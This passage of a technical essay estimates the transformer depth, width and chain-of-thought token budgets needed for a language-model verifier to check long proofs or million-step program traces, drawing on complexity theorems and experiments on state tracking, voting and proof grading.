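The figure of 4.8 layers per doubling also depends on how the models are trained. He and colleagues trained their own models on the same problem, and these tracked about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. That is about one layer per doubling at first and two later. Merrill and Sabharwal's fit predicts only 31 steps at eight layers. The inputs had at most 128 permutations, so 110 may also be close to the most the test could measure. If each layer combined blocks only in pairs, four layers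 would cover only 16 steps, so the four-layer model probably combines more than two blocks in some layers.

The fit is a rough guide to what specialized training achieves with up to 24 layers. It is of little use for estimating what general-purpose models can do, since they do much worse on this task in one pass. A verifier also still makes some errors at a length where its accuracy is 95%.

#### Width

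In a second series, Merrill and Sabharwal fixed the depth at six layers and varied the length w of the vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers. The fit was

n = 7.2 log2 w − 41.7,

with r² = 0.98. Doubling the width therefore adds about seven permutations, whereas 4.8 more layers double the length. At w = 512 this gives 23, in agreement with the first fit. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, 5,376 numbers, it gives 47.

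Taken literally, the formula implies that a six-layer model would need vectors of about 10^43 numbers to handle 1,000 permutations. This probably overstates the minimum width, because lookup tables for blocks of ten would also cover 1,000 permutations in three rounds, though each table has about 6 × 10^17 rows. A design with r rounds reaches lengths that grow as the r-th power of log w, and four widths within a factor of eight aren't enough to distinguish that curve from a straight line. Both estimates require impractical widths, so adding layers is a far more practical way to handle longer inputs for this problem.

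### The size of the state

The formula 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 has no term for the number of states, because a regular language fixes that number in advance. More states need a wider model. Merrill and Sabharwal's table has a row for every pair of effects, so the swap program's 120 possible effects need 14,400 rows. A general machine with q states can have up to q^q effects, since an effect may send each state to any state. With ten states, there can be up to 10^10 effects and 10^20 rows.

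Liu, Ash and colleagues avoid the table by storing an effect as a list of where each state goes. The vectors then grow in proportion to q and the feed-forward stage in proportion to q². If the constants were one, the roughly 21,500 neurons in each feed-forward stage of Gemma 3 27B would cover about 146 states. That is enough for the 120 possible orders of five numbers but not the 720 orders of six. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this construction uses different weights for each input length and omits a standard part of the transformer, so 146 is only a rough guide.

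Counting states can make a check look harder than it is, because the combined effect of many steps sometimes has a short description. The effect of a block of swaps on six numbers fits into six digits, and the model can combine two such effects by picking digits. A 64-bit counter has 2^64 states, but "add 5" followed by "add 7" is "add 12". *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the general condition that a series of updates must combine into a simpler one-step function. If b layers can combine two effects, a multiple of b × log2 n layers can combine n of them. An estimate should therefore be based on the space that the combined effect takes up, rather than on the number of states.

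Some machines don't need more layers for longer inputs. For example, one layer can decide whether a string has an odd number of ones by counting them and looking up the result. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a fixed depth is enough for every machine whose effects involve only solvable groups. But that depth grows as q² log q, where q is the number of states. With five states and a constant factor of one, it is about 58 layers, so combining in pairs takes fewer layers for inputs of up to 8,192 symbols.

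These counts apply to pure transformers. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers, which pass a state from one token to the next, need a separate analysis. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) studies such models.

### Checks that stay deep

Combining steps in pairs fails when the effect of two steps has no description much shorter than a table of all states. Suppose one line of a program swaps places 1 and 2 of a list, and the next swaps place 3 with the place whose number is now in place 1. The second line's effect depends on the list at that moment. For a list of five numbers, a table with 120 rows, one for each ordering, can still describe the combined effect. But a program with a million bits of memory can have 2^1,000,000 states, too many for any table.

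#### Circuit evaluation

The standard example is the circuit value problem, where the input describes a Boolean circuit and its input bits, and the task is to compute the output. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can solve it with two layers for each level of gates. All gates start undefined. In the first layer of each pair, every reference to a gate fetches that gate's current value. In the second, each gate collects the values of its inputs and, if they are all defined, computes its own value. A gate at level 10 therefore gets its value in the tenth repetition of the pair.

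With this method, 32 layers handle at most 16 levels and 80 layers handle at most 40, before counting the layers that prepare the input. Doubling the number of layers doubles the maximum number of levels, whereas for a regular language it roughly squares the maximum input length.

The circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time translates into it. According to *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, nobody has found a fast parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem. "Fast" here means using polynomially many gates and a depth of at most a fixed power of log n, and NC is the class of problems that can be solved this way. Most complexity theorists expect P to be larger than NC, but nobody has proved it.

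Deduction from rules with several premises is P-complete too, and a verifier faces it when a proof leaves out a stretch of such reasoning.

A check in NC can still be too deep for one pass. Svete and colleagues extended their result matching padded transformers to circuit classes, showing that models that repeat their layers a number of times proportional to (log n)^d correspond to circuits of that depth. For d = 2 and a million tokens, (log2 n)² is about 400, so repeating even a single layer that many times would require more depth than current models have.

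#### Running a general program

Several constructions make a transformer execute a program one instruction at a time by looping a fixed block of layers. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) does this with a single kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or negative. SUBLEQ alone is enough to write any program. *ALTA* (2024) reduces the number of layers, and *Loom* (2026) provides 22 kinds of instruction, so programs need fewer instructions.

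| Construction | Layers per instruction | Instructions in 32 layers | Instructions in 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBLEQ, 2023 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| SUBLEQ, 2024 | 3 | 10 | 26 |
| 22 kinds of instruction, 2026 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The three-layer version is faster but needs more width, because its feed-forward stage grows with the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold. Before any constant factor, that is about 17 million neurons for 8-bit values and about 3 × 10^14 for 16-bit values.

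These figures apply to programs about which the verifier has no prior information. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many practical problems, including physical simulation and mathematical question answering, are serial in this strong sense. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's state many updates later is P-complete, even though there are only eight rules. They also caution that a problem that is hard in general may still have a parallel method that covers most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be easy to compute in parallel when the exact one isn't.

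The million-swap program that repeats the same eight lines has a shortcut. Without one, a million general instructions would take three million layers even in the fastest of these constructions, so an 80-layer verifier would need either the program's trace or a chain of thought.

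## Budget the chain-of-thought tokens for a long proof or program trace

Once a model can write a chain of thought, the main limit on a long check is the number of tokens rather than the number of layers. Theorems describe how the token count grows with the length of the computation, but setting a budget also requires the size of the proof or trace and the error rate per step.

### What a chain of a given length can do

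A very short chain adds little in theory. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes about log n tokens stays in the same class as one that writes none, AC0 or TC0 depending on its precision. Their proof simulates the transformer with a circuit that runs a copy of the forward pass for every possible chain in parallel, then selects the chain the model would have written. With a fixed vocabulary, there are polynomially many chains of log n tokens, so the circuit stays polynomial in size.

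At a fixed length, this result rules out almost nothing. Gemma 3 27B chooses from 2^18 tokens, so there are n^18 possible chains of log2 n tokens. With one copy of the pass per chain, n = 10^6 requires 10^108 copies. Even a chain of two tokens requires 7 × 10^10 copies, or about 7 × 10^29 gates. Twenty tokens could therefore help a real verifier substantially, since they allow a computation up to 21 times as deep.

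Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T chain-of-thought tokens, one for each gate's value. The encoding of each position specifies the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward stage combines them. To compute "x2 AND NOT x1", the model reads the two bits, writes the value of NOT x1, and then writes the value of the AND.

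This is a wasteful use of a forward pass, which in Gemma 3 27B has about 10^14 gates. If the vectors may grow polynomially with n, Li and colleagues' theorem becomes exact at log precision: a transformer that writes T tokens can compute the same functions as a circuit of about T + 1 gates, each of which may be an entire TC0 circuit. A budget should therefore count how often the model must write something down, given how much serial work it can do between tokens. The construction for regular languages handles 64 permutations in 32 layers. A verifier that writes the running product once every 64 permutations needs about 16,000 tokens for a list of a million. It also needs extra layers to find the right block.

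For general programs, the number of tokens grows with the running time. In Brösamle and Eckstein's simulation of a Turing machine, each token records the new state, the symbols written and the head moves for one step. To read a tape cell, the model searches for the latest token that records a write to that cell. Li and colleagues' method needs more tokens, t log t for t steps, which is about 20 million for a million steps if the constant factor is one.

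Having the model continue from periodic summaries of the tape contents, state and head positions shortens the context without reducing the total number of chain-of-thought tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein make each segment about as long as the summary that starts it. If summaries were more frequent, they would make up most of the total, and if they were less frequent, the context would grow larger than the machine's memory.

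### Lower bounds on chain length

Some problems provably need longer chains than others. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for every ε > 0, transformers can solve some problems with about n^(1+ε) tokens that they can't solve with any constant multiple of n.

The proof starts from the fact that roughly r² + n² steps are enough for a Turing machine to simulate a transformer that writes r tokens. Turing machines with more time can solve more problems, so transformers that write n^9 tokens can solve problems that those writing n tokens cannot. To narrow the gap, suppose that n and n^(1+ε) tokens were equally powerful. Padding the inputs with blanks would extend the equality to n^(1+2ε), then n^(1+3ε), and eventually past n^9, which contradicts the first result.

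For n = 10^6 and ε = 0.01, the longer chain has only 15% more tokens. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, so it does not separate the two budgets at that length. It also does not include a natural check that needs the longer chain.

The simulation also gives a lower bound on the number of tokens for any check with a known minimum running time. A check that needs more than about r² + n² Turing machine steps needs more than r tokens. With an input of a million tokens, n² alone is 10^12, so the bound applies only to checks that provably take longer than that. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, point out that hardly any specific problems have unconditional lower bounds above linear time.

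#### Bounds for simplified models

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that several natural problems need chains at least proportional to the input length if each attention head copies from a single position. These problems include computing parity, the middle digit of a product and the median of a list. Deciding whether a path joins two vertices of a graph needs a chain at least proportional to the number of edges times the length of a vertex's name.

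The argument for parity runs as follows:

1. Fix a small share of the input bits so that they attract the attention heads. Each vector in the model then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n.
2. For H heads, L layers and a chain of g tokens, fixing another c × H × L × g bits determines every token of the chain and the answer.
3. Nobody can determine the parity of a string without fixing all its bits, so c × H × L × g must be at least about n.

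Gemma 3 27B has 32 heads in each of 62 layers, so H × L is 1,984. If c were 1, a million bits would require about 500 tokens. The real c may be far larger, which would make the minimum correspondingly smaller. The theorem also does not apply to softmax attention, which the model uses, and a single softmax layer can in principle count the ones.

Tomlinson and colleagues used a different simplified model, in which only a fixed number of bits and of attended tokens can cross any dividing line in the text while the transformer produces one token. They proved that deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a number of chain-of-thought tokens proportional to the input length n. So does finding two earlier numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number. But parity needs no chain of thought in this model, because one bit summarises everything before the line.

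The two sets of bounds therefore differ on parity, the simplest test case. Each is correct for its own abstraction, but neither gives a minimum token budget for a deployed verifier.

#### Chains that models write

Experiments are more informative about the slope. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, using a chain that gave the parity after each bit. The models still succeeded when the chain contained only every third step, but not with much larger gaps. When the task was to compute a median, leaving out every second step caused some failures. Dots helped far less than intermediate results, even when there were more dots than input tokens, so the budget has to count tokens that carry results, not filler.

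Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their two problems and on graph connectivity, using 500 examples at each size up to 101. Accuracy fell quickly to chance without reasoning but was nearly perfect with it, and the number of tokens grew roughly linearly with size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for 101 items on two of the tasks, or 80 to 90 tokens per item.

On two of the tasks, GPT-5.2 reached nearly perfect accuracy at size 101 with a chain of 200 words, or about two words per item, but not with 50 or 100 words. This was much less than it used by default, so a model's default token use can greatly exceed what the task requires.

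The same experiments included tasks that need little communication, such as testing whether two strings are equal. The models did this almost perfectly without reasoning, and with reasoning they did not use more tokens on longer inputs. This is encouraging for verifiers that have a full trace, because they mostly make comparisons of that kind.

### The budget for a million steps

Suppose the verifier has only the program and a claimed result, so it has to write the trace itself. The number of tokens written is the number of steps times the tokens per step. The model also has to read some text again in each call:

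tokens read again = number of calls × (program or proof context + current state).

Twenty tokens per step is reasonable for a compact format. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) excludes training traces with more than 10,000 events or more than 1 MB of data. A trace at both limits has 100 bytes per event, or about 25 tokens at four bytes per token. A million-step trace would be 100 times longer than the event limit allows.

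Reasoning in prose takes more tokens than writing a structured trace. *CWM* (2025) describes an open-weight model trained to predict how programs run. On short functions, the model used an average of 497 tokens for a structured trace and 1,164 for prose. The structured traces were less accurate, giving the right result 88% of the time, compared with 94% for prose.

The table assumes 20 tokens per step. The speed and price are illustrative round numbers that readers can scale to a particular model.

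| Quantity | For a million steps |
|---|---|
| Tokens written | 20 million |
| Context windows of a million tokens | 20 |
| Responses of up to 128,000 tokens | 157 |
| Time at 100 tokens per second | 2.3 days |
| Cost at $10 per million tokens written | $200 |
| Error per step that allows 90% overall success | 1.05 × 10^-7 |
| The same error per token | 5 × 10^-9 |

Re-reading adds few tokens if each call is long. If the program and current state take 50,000 tokens, each window has room for 950,000 new ones, so the job takes 22 windows and the model re-reads 1.1 million tokens. If every step were a separate call with a 1,000-token prompt, the model would read a billion tokens, 50 times as many as it writes.

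Gemma 3 27B would need about 6.5 × 10^17 multiply-adds to write 20 million tokens in windows of 128,000. Reading a supplied trace of the same length takes almost as many, but the model can process all of that trace's tokens in parallel, while it must write its own trace one token at a time.

### The size of real proofs and traces

A recent formal proof exceeds this budget. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports a first version with about 3.2 million lines of Lean code. Keeping only the code the final theorem depends on reduced it to 2.8 million lines. At an assumed 10 to 20 tokens per line, the shorter version has 28 to 56 million tokens and would fill 28 to 56 windows of one million tokens each.

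*Ripple* (2026), a formal library about computing with chemical reactions, has about 768,000 lines in roughly 920 files. On the same assumption, that is 8 to 15 million tokens in total, or an average of 8,000 to 17,000 per file. A file of that size fits easily into a context window, but checking it also requires the definitions and lemmas it imports.

A proof's line count can understate the work of checking it. A line of Lean may call an automated procedure, and the source does not record every inference the procedure made. A model that reads only the source has to work out the missing inferences itself.

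Proofs from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution, can be far longer. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that any colouring of the whole numbers up to 7,825 in two colours leaves some Pythagorean triple in a single colour. Their proof takes up about 200 terabytes, which at four bytes per token is 5 × 10^13 tokens, or 50 million windows of a million tokens each. Checking one line of such a proof can also require following a chain of forced values, a form of deduction from several premises for which no shallow method is known.

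Program traces grow even faster. A processor core runs about a billion instructions per second. At 20 tokens each, one second of computation produces 20 billion tokens, enough to fill 20,000 million-token windows. One such window holds the trace of only 50 microseconds of computation. Tracing source-code lines instead of machine instructions shortens the trace, but the gap is far too large for a better format to close.

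### How errors accumulate

If each of s steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance that all succeed is (1 − ε)^s. For a million steps to all succeed with 90% probability, ε has to be about 10^-7. An error rate of one in a thousand, which would look excellent on most tests, would produce a thousand errors on average over those million steps.

Sampling can cause errors even when the right token is the most likely one. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that developers often draw tokens at random from the model's distribution, whereas theoretical constructions are deterministic. With random sampling at full temperature, the total probability of the wrong tokens must average at most 5 × 10^-9 per position.

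#### False alarms and missed errors

When the verifier has a full trace, the 10^-7 figure applies only to false alarms. The verifier must avoid a false alarm on all million steps to accept a correct trace, so its false-alarm rate has to be about 10^-7 per step. It only has to flag the bad step to reject a trace that contains one, so missing one bad step in ten would give a 10% chance of accepting that trace.

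The verifier can use this difference by rechecking only the flagged steps. Suppose each check raises a false alarm on one good step in a thousand and misses one bad step in ten, with independent errors. In a correct trace of a million steps, the first round flags about 1,000 steps, the second leaves about one, and the third leaves 0.001 on average. The trace therefore passes 99.9% of the time, and the three rounds take just over a million checks. But the verifier catches a bad step only if it flags that step in all three rounds, which happens 73% of the time.

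#### Voting

When the model writes the trace itself, repeated sampling can correct errors before later steps use them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample answers for each step until one leads every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is a single competing wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

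1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of a million gives the chance that the whole run succeeds. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) samples on average.

| Error of one answer | Votes ahead (k) | Samples per step | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 4 | 99% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 98% |

So a small number of votes is enough, and k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. With k = 3, the system made every move correctly.

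The budget far exceeded 20 tokens per step. The system accepted answers of up to 750 tokens, so three answers per step could take up to 2.4 billion tokens across the whole run. It discarded longer or badly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong and tended to occur on the same steps. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

Voting relies on errors being largely independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step had an error in both. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them made repeated errors on the same step more common than they would be if errors were independent. More votes will not fix a step that the model systematically misunderstands. The experiment also supplied the strategy and had a small, fully specified state, neither of which is typical of a prose proof.

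Giving each call more steps reduces re-reading but makes whole answers less likely to match. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with 99.9% accuracy per step, a call of 100 steps costs 10% more per step than a call of one. For 1,000 steps the cost per step is 2.7 times as high, and for 10,000 it is 22,000 times as high. These factors assume that accuracy stays constant within a call. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and that models make more errors when their context already contains some. Letting the models think before answering reduced this effect.

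#### Measuring a very small error rate

If a test of 10,000 steps finds no errors, the error rate per step is below about 3 × 10^-4 with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 10^-7 takes about 30 million correct steps, which is more than the check itself contains. With voting, a developer can directly measure a single-vote error rate near one in a thousand and use the formula to calculate the rate after voting, but the result then depends on errors being independent between votes.

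In their Sudoku experiments, Brösamle and Eckstein also trained a 12-layer model that writes a summary after every 512 working tokens. It trained on searches of up to 4,096 tokens and then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take 1 to 9 million tokens each. If errors were independent, this success rate would imply between 10^-8 and 10^-7 harmful errors per token. A chain of 20 million tokens would then succeed about 80% of the time at the lower error rate and about 15% at the higher one. A specialised model can therefore come close to the required accuracy, at least on one simple algorithm whose memory needs stay constant.

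### Ways to cut the budget

#### Check a supplied trace in parallel

With a full trace, the verifier can split a million steps into 1,000 pieces of 1,000 steps each, because each step needs only local checks. Each piece has 20,000 tokens and repeats the last line of the previous piece. If every call also reads 5,000 tokens of program, the verifier reads 25 million tokens in total and writes only 1,000 verdicts.

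However, someone has to provide the trace, and each piece has to include whatever its steps refer to, which in a proof may be a lemma from another file. Smaller pieces are easier to check but repeat more context. To accept correct traces 90% of the time, the verifier must also raise at most one false alarm per 10,000 pieces.

#### Write summaries

Suppose the state fits into 10,000 tokens and the model writes a summary after every 90,000 working tokens. A chain of 20 million working tokens then takes 223 segments, and the summaries add about 2.2 million tokens. The context never exceeds 110,000 tokens. Each attention head in each layer compares about 1.3 × 10^12 pairs of tokens, versus 10^13 if the chain filled 20 windows of one million tokens each.

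The model can't correct a wrong summary by rereading the discarded text unless another system has kept it. Summaries also help little when the state is large, because a gigabyte of program memory can't, in general, be summarized in 10,000 tokens.

With an external memory, a model does not have to copy the whole state. Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent with fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. The memory must be large enough to hold the state, and each lookup adds a call.

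#### Check a random sample

If 1% of the steps in a trace are wrong, a random sample of 299 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If each step and the line before it take 40 tokens together, the sample takes only about 12,000 tokens, plus the program.

But if one step in a million is wrong, the same sample has a 0.03% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 90% requires checking 900,000 steps. Sampling can therefore estimate the quality of a large collection of traces, but it can't establish that one proof is correct. Theorists have known since the early 1990s how to encode proofs so that any false proof contains many detectable errors, but a program has to do the encoding and needs a precise formal statement to start from.

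#### Use an interpreter or proof checker

The model can run the program with a short tool call and compare the output with the claim. A million ordinary instructions take about a millisecond to execute. The verifier no longer needs an error rate of 10^-7, but it does need a correct interpreter and the right program and input.

A proof checker does the same for a formal proof. In *AIProver* (2026), Lean checks that the proof is valid and contains no placeholders for missing parts. A judge still has to decide whether the formal theorem states the original one, with the same definitions and no added assumptions. For the Poincaré conjecture, the model then has to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 2.8 million lines.

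Translation into Lean is the main cost. The Poincaré project spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers, and also needed expert guidance. The work on *Ripple* took roughly four months, with AI agents writing almost all the code. It also exposed gaps in the source material, some through Lean errors and others through explicit counterexamples. Formalization can therefore find the unmarked gaps that make prose proofs hard to budget for.

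| Method for a million steps | Tokens written or read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write the whole trace | 20 million written | One error can ruin the result |
| Check a supplied trace in 1,000 pieces | 25 million read | Needs a full trace and few false alarms |
| Write the trace with summaries | 22 million written | A wrong summary affects everything after it |
| Check 299 random steps | 12,000 read, plus the program | Misses rare errors |
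| Run an interpreter | A short tool call | Needs an executable program and the right input |

For a program, the interpreter is almost always the best choice. For a proof that nobody has formalized, local checks by a model may take less work than formalizing it, if its steps are small enough for the model to check.

### Measurements of model graders

Tests of model graders mostly use proofs that are short by these standards. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected candidate solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared experts' grades with those of a range of models. They also generated flawed proofs to deceive graders. Their best method treats each possible score as an option and divides further grading effort among them. It reduced grading error by 14% compared with the previous best grader and raised a measure of agreement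 with the experts by 26.4%. That measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so it gives partial credit for nearly correct scores, which a verifier with only two verdicts cannot receive.

Cost already limits the use of models to grade proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models judge proofs well, but found them too expensive for a large benchmark. The three cheaper models it tried, OPC-R1-8B, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-120B, were either not accurate enough or biased towards proofs from particular models. The benchmark therefore uses problems with a final answer.

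Checking a final answer takes far fewer tokens than checking a proof. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B compares a proposed answer with the known one, using at most 4,096 output tokens. On 72 outputs, its verdicts all matched a direct comparison with the answer key. The number of tokens needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but the check can't detect a bad argument that reaches the right answer.

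*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) measured, by program length, how accurately models could tell whether a program satisfies or violates a property. Combining further training on bug traces with reasoning before the verdict improved detection at every length in the paper's table, but accuracy still fell on longer programs.

| Lines of code | Violations detected, base model | Violations detected, after training and with reasoning |
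|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| 101–200 | 30.4% | 57.1% |

Accuracy on programs without a violation stayed fairly stable as length grew, so the extra errors were mostly missed violations, the more dangerous kind for a verifier. Overall accuracy on a test set with few violations would hide most of the decline.

Between 201 and 400 lines, the models that reasoned also did much worse on correct programs, because they ran out of output tokens before reaching a verdict. A test with a fixed token limit therefore counts both unfinished and wrong answers as failures, and a larger budget can fix only the unfinished ones. Anyone measuring a verifier on long inputs should record the two separately.

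## Test whether a trained model reaches what its size allows

A model's layer count limits what it can compute with the best possible weights, but training may find much worse weights. So the construction that multiplies 16,384 permutations in 62 layers does not show that any existing 62-layer model can multiply even four permutations.

He and colleagues found a simple case of this gap when they trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 60 in one forward pass. The models solved lists of eight numbers when the training targets included the correct running total at every position, but did no better than guessing when the only target was the final answer. The first result shows that suitable weights exist, so training failed to find them in the second case.

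They also tested a non-commutative solvable group with 60 elements. Shallow threshold circuits can solve its word problem at every length. But on lists of 128 elements, four-layer models got only a quarter of the products right, even when trained with a target at every position. The models had learned to narrow the answer to four candidates by counting, then guessed among them. He and colleagues conclude that training failed to find the rest of the method, though the theorem does not establish whether four layers are enough for it.

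### Small models on the A5 word problem

The A5 models that tracked about 8, 30 and 110 steps with two, four and eight layers used vectors of 512 numbers. They trained on random lists, again with the correct running product at every position. He et al. counted steps up to the last position before accuracy on new lists fell below 90%. With two and four layers, this count stayed about the same when the lists got longer, which suggests that depth rather than the amount of text set the limit.

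Models that wrote the running product after every permutation were right every time, at all lengths up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer showed the same pattern, reaching 71% to 80% at length 32 with their chain and at most 1.9% without it.

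Four-layer models whose chains included only every second product, or fewer, did no better than guessing. The theorems do not explain this, because writing every second product requires multiplying only three permutations per token, and four-layer models without a chain tracked about 30. The likely cause is the training signal, since the models without a chain had a target at every position.

In principle, a 32-layer verifier needs to write only one product for every 64 permutations, but a token budget based on that figure depends on training finding the method. It is safer to budget for one written result per step. Some tasks need fewer, since the parity models of Amiri and colleagues still worked when their chain contained only every third step.

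### Remove the chain and choose a baseline

We can test what a model can do in one forward pass by asking for an immediate answer, or by letting it finish its chain of thought and then replacing that text with filler. The two methods can give very different results. On parity, He and colleagues found that four-layer models trained to answer immediately succeeded in 15 of 18 runs. Models trained to write a chain were right every time, but their accuracy fell to 50% when filler replaced the chain. Failure after the chain is erased therefore shows that the model relies on it, not that a forward pass could not do the task.

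A model limited to a short answer can still use more than one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which used a limit of 32 tokens for some of its tests, acknowledges this. Commercial models can also generate reasoning that the tester does not see. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), GPT-6 Luna produced a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens on long documents, even at the lowest reasoning level available. The tester therefore has to check the token count that the provider reports.

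The baseline should be the best score possible without doing the task. Lee wrote documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms, and asked models for everyone's final room. In one of the five documents with 1,000 swaps, everyone happened to end up back in their starting room, so the answer "nobody moved" was right. Across the five documents, that answer put an average of 1.4 people in the right room. Three of the ten models tested at this length scored below that average.

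The format of the input also affects the results, so a test of length should keep the format fixed while the length changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) tests models on the same sequences of variable assignments written in six formats. On the easiest sequences, small models were nearly perfect in one format and close to chance when the same assignments were written as spreadsheet edits. Repeating the whole test in a second format helps to show whether a model fails because it misreads the assignments or because it loses track of the variables' values.

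### Pretrained models without written reasoning

He and colleagues also gave the A5 word problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They presented each of the 60 permutations as a named orientation of an object, such as "Upright-North". The prompt gave a starting orientation and a list of rotations, and stated the result of each rotation from every possible orientation. The model had to name the final orientation. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 200 lists of each length and, for comparison, its accuracy on addition modulo 60 in the same wording.

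| Steps | A5, with chain | A5, chain replaced by filler | Addition modulo 60, with chain | Addition modulo 60, chain replaced by filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| 6 | 37% | 2% | 32% | 2% |
| 8 | 29% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| 16 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Without a chain, no Qwen3 model scored above 3.0% on A5 at any length. Random guessing on 200 lists would score 3.0% or more about one time in eight, so these scores are not evidence of any ability.

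With 64 layers, the number in Qwen3-32B, the pairwise construction handles 16,384 permutations, and the depth fit for purpose-trained models extrapolates to about 100,000. These figures are not fully comparable to Qwen3's results, because they assume that the multiplication rules are in the model's weights. Qwen3 had to find the rules in the prompt, in a notation it had not been trained on. But four steps take only four consecutive lookups, so depth is unlikely to explain the poor results in a 64-layer model. The models did equally badly on addition modulo 60, which has a shallow solution, so the serial nature of A5 does not explain the results either.

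The scores with a chain are probably also too low, because He and colleagues stopped each chain at 2,048 tokens. When Lee tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on lists of 8 to 32 permutations of five objects, it wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per step. At that rate, eight steps take about 1,900 tokens and 16 take about 3,800. If Qwen3-32B writes at a similar rate, the limit would have cut off most of its longer chains.

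Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of two-step lists right without visible reasoning and 96% with it. With reasoning, it also solved every list of 8, 16 and 32 steps, and 24 of 25 lists of 64. Without reasoning, it usually repeated the latest permutation, so it may have partly misunderstood what to report.

Another of Lee's experiments tests reading the steps separately from combining them. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, answered 296 of 299 one-step lists correctly but only 2 of 299 two-step lists. Lee then trained a small classifier on the vectors from one of the model's middle layers, without changing the model. The classifier identified every step in 299 inputs of 43,687 steps each. The vectors therefore contained information about each step, but the model failed to combine two steps.

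Training on ordinary text seems to develop this ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers on questions that require following a link and then retrieving a birth year. Two attention layers are enough for this in theory, but models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens scored only about 50%. Most of their advantage over other models disappeared when the input contained 500 tokens of background text.

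### Mathematics problems without the chain

He and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They let open models reason, edited the reasoning, and then made the models answer immediately.

Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. The choice of replacement made little difference, as filler, random tokens, a repeated question and an empty chain gave results within 11 points of one another.

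These losses do not measure how serial the problems are, because nobody knows what a shallow circuit could score on them. The remaining accuracy is only a lower bound on what a single pass could achieve, since the models were trained to reason before answering.

Cutting the chain short is more informative for anyone who wants to save tokens.

| Share of chain kept (Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024) | Correct answers | Problems whose kept text already contains the answer |
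|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The model rarely finished the remaining work in its last pass. So a verifier will probably do badly if it runs out of tokens halfway through a check and the developer forces a verdict.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, so the answer was still easy to find. Shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy to its level with an empty chain. That drop is weak evidence about the chain, because He and colleagues also constructed two transformers that write identical chains but respond to this shuffle in opposite ways.

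### Long inputs with written reasoning

With reasoning, the best current models can track a state for much longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right on all five of Lee's documents with 1,000 room swaps. Sonnet used a median of about 28 reasoning tokens per swap and GPT-6.1 Sol about 16, close to the 20 per step budgeted for a million-step check. But five successes out of five show only that a model's success rate is above about 55%, with 95% confidence.

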